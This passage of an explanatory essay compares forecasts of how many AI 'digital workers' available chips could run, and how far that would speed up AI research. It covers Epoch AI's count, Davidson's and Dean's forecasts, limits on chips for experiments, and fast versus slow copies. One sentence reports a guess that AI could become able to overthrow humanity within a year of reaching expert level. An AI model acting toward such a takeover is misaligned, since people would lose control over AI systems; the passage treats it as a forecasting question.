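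01.me projects 1.4 billion digital employees for 2030 and 72 billion for 2035. For 2030, its table assumes ten times as many chips and a 14-fold gain in efficiency, but multiplying 6.8 million by both factors gives only about 950 million. The factors listed for 2035 give 21 billion, less than a third of the projected total.

The BlueDot participants thought the count would matter most if AI stopped improving soon after it reached human level. A government could halt development, for example, or a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. The economy would then be limited to roughly the number of AI workers that existing hardware could run.

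### Forecasts of faster AI research

Far fewer workers could make a difference in AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. The estimate of seven million digital workers is 700 times that number, and even the low end of its interval, 400,000, is 40 times that number.

Davidson expected this difference to make progress extremely fast. If GPT-6 were as good at AI research as OpenAI's average researcher, the company could go from hundreds of researchers to tens of millions, about 100,000 times as many. His best guess in Planned Obsolescence was that AI could take less than a year to go from expert human level to being able to overthrow humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI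 that can do all of them.

Researchers also need chips for experiments, and running AI researchers leaves fewer chips for that. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes this objection and guesses that a lab uses about 60% of its computing power to serve customers, 30% to train its next model and 10% for experiments. If experiments limit progress and the AI's ideas are only as good as those of the best human researchers, the lab should run no AI researchers. Moving half the experiment chips to AI researchers would halve the number of experiments, so the average experiment would have to be more than twice as valuable to make up for it.

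Dean's forecast takes this limit into account. The leading company uses only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers throughout 2027, because a larger share would leave too little for experiments. The share for experiments rises from 14% to 35% over the year. If 6% of Epoch AI's 7 million workers did research, there would be 420,000 researchers. That would still be a very large staff, but the number of experiments could not grow in proportion to it.

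The number of workers also explains little of the acceleration in *AI 2027*. Copies multiplied by speed give the equivalent of 5.2 million people at the start of 2027 and 19 million at the end, less than a fourfold increase. Dean's multiplier for the pace of AI research grows from 4 to 2,000 in the same period, or 500-fold. Most of that increase must come from the assumption that the AI improves from a superhuman programmer to a superintelligence. Someone who doubts the forecast has more reason to question that assumption than the worker count.

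### A million slow copies or a few fast ones

A count of workers also doesn't show how fast each one works. Davidson noted that OpenAI could run 1 million AIs at ten times human speed, or 100,000 at 100 times, instead of 10 million at human speed, and all three options have the same total output. Under the k² rule, however, each copy that runs 100 times as fast replaces 1,000 slow ones, so OpenAI could run only 10,000 fast copies instead of 10 million slow ones, with a tenth of the total output.

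The fast copies are far better for a proof that takes ten years of thought, with each step depending on the last. One of them would finish in about 37 days, while 10 million slow copies would still need ten years. The slow copies are better if the work is 10 million unrelated tasks that each take a person a week. They would finish in a week, while each of the 10,000 fast copies would need ten weeks to do its 1,000 tasks. If running copies faster didn't reduce their total output, as in Davidson's version, there would be 100,000 fast copies, which would also finish in a week, and there would be little reason to prefer slow ones.

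Many slow copies have another advantage over a few fast ones when the AI learns from people. Steinhardt expected copies to share what they learn, so that a million simultaneous conversations could improve every copy. Customers don't reply any sooner to an AI that thinks 100 times as fast, so a few fast copies would gather experience more slowly than a million slow ones.

Dean guesses that AI companies will value speed and copies about equally in 2027. He expects them to shift slightly towards speed in 2028, because adding more copies would bring less and less benefit.
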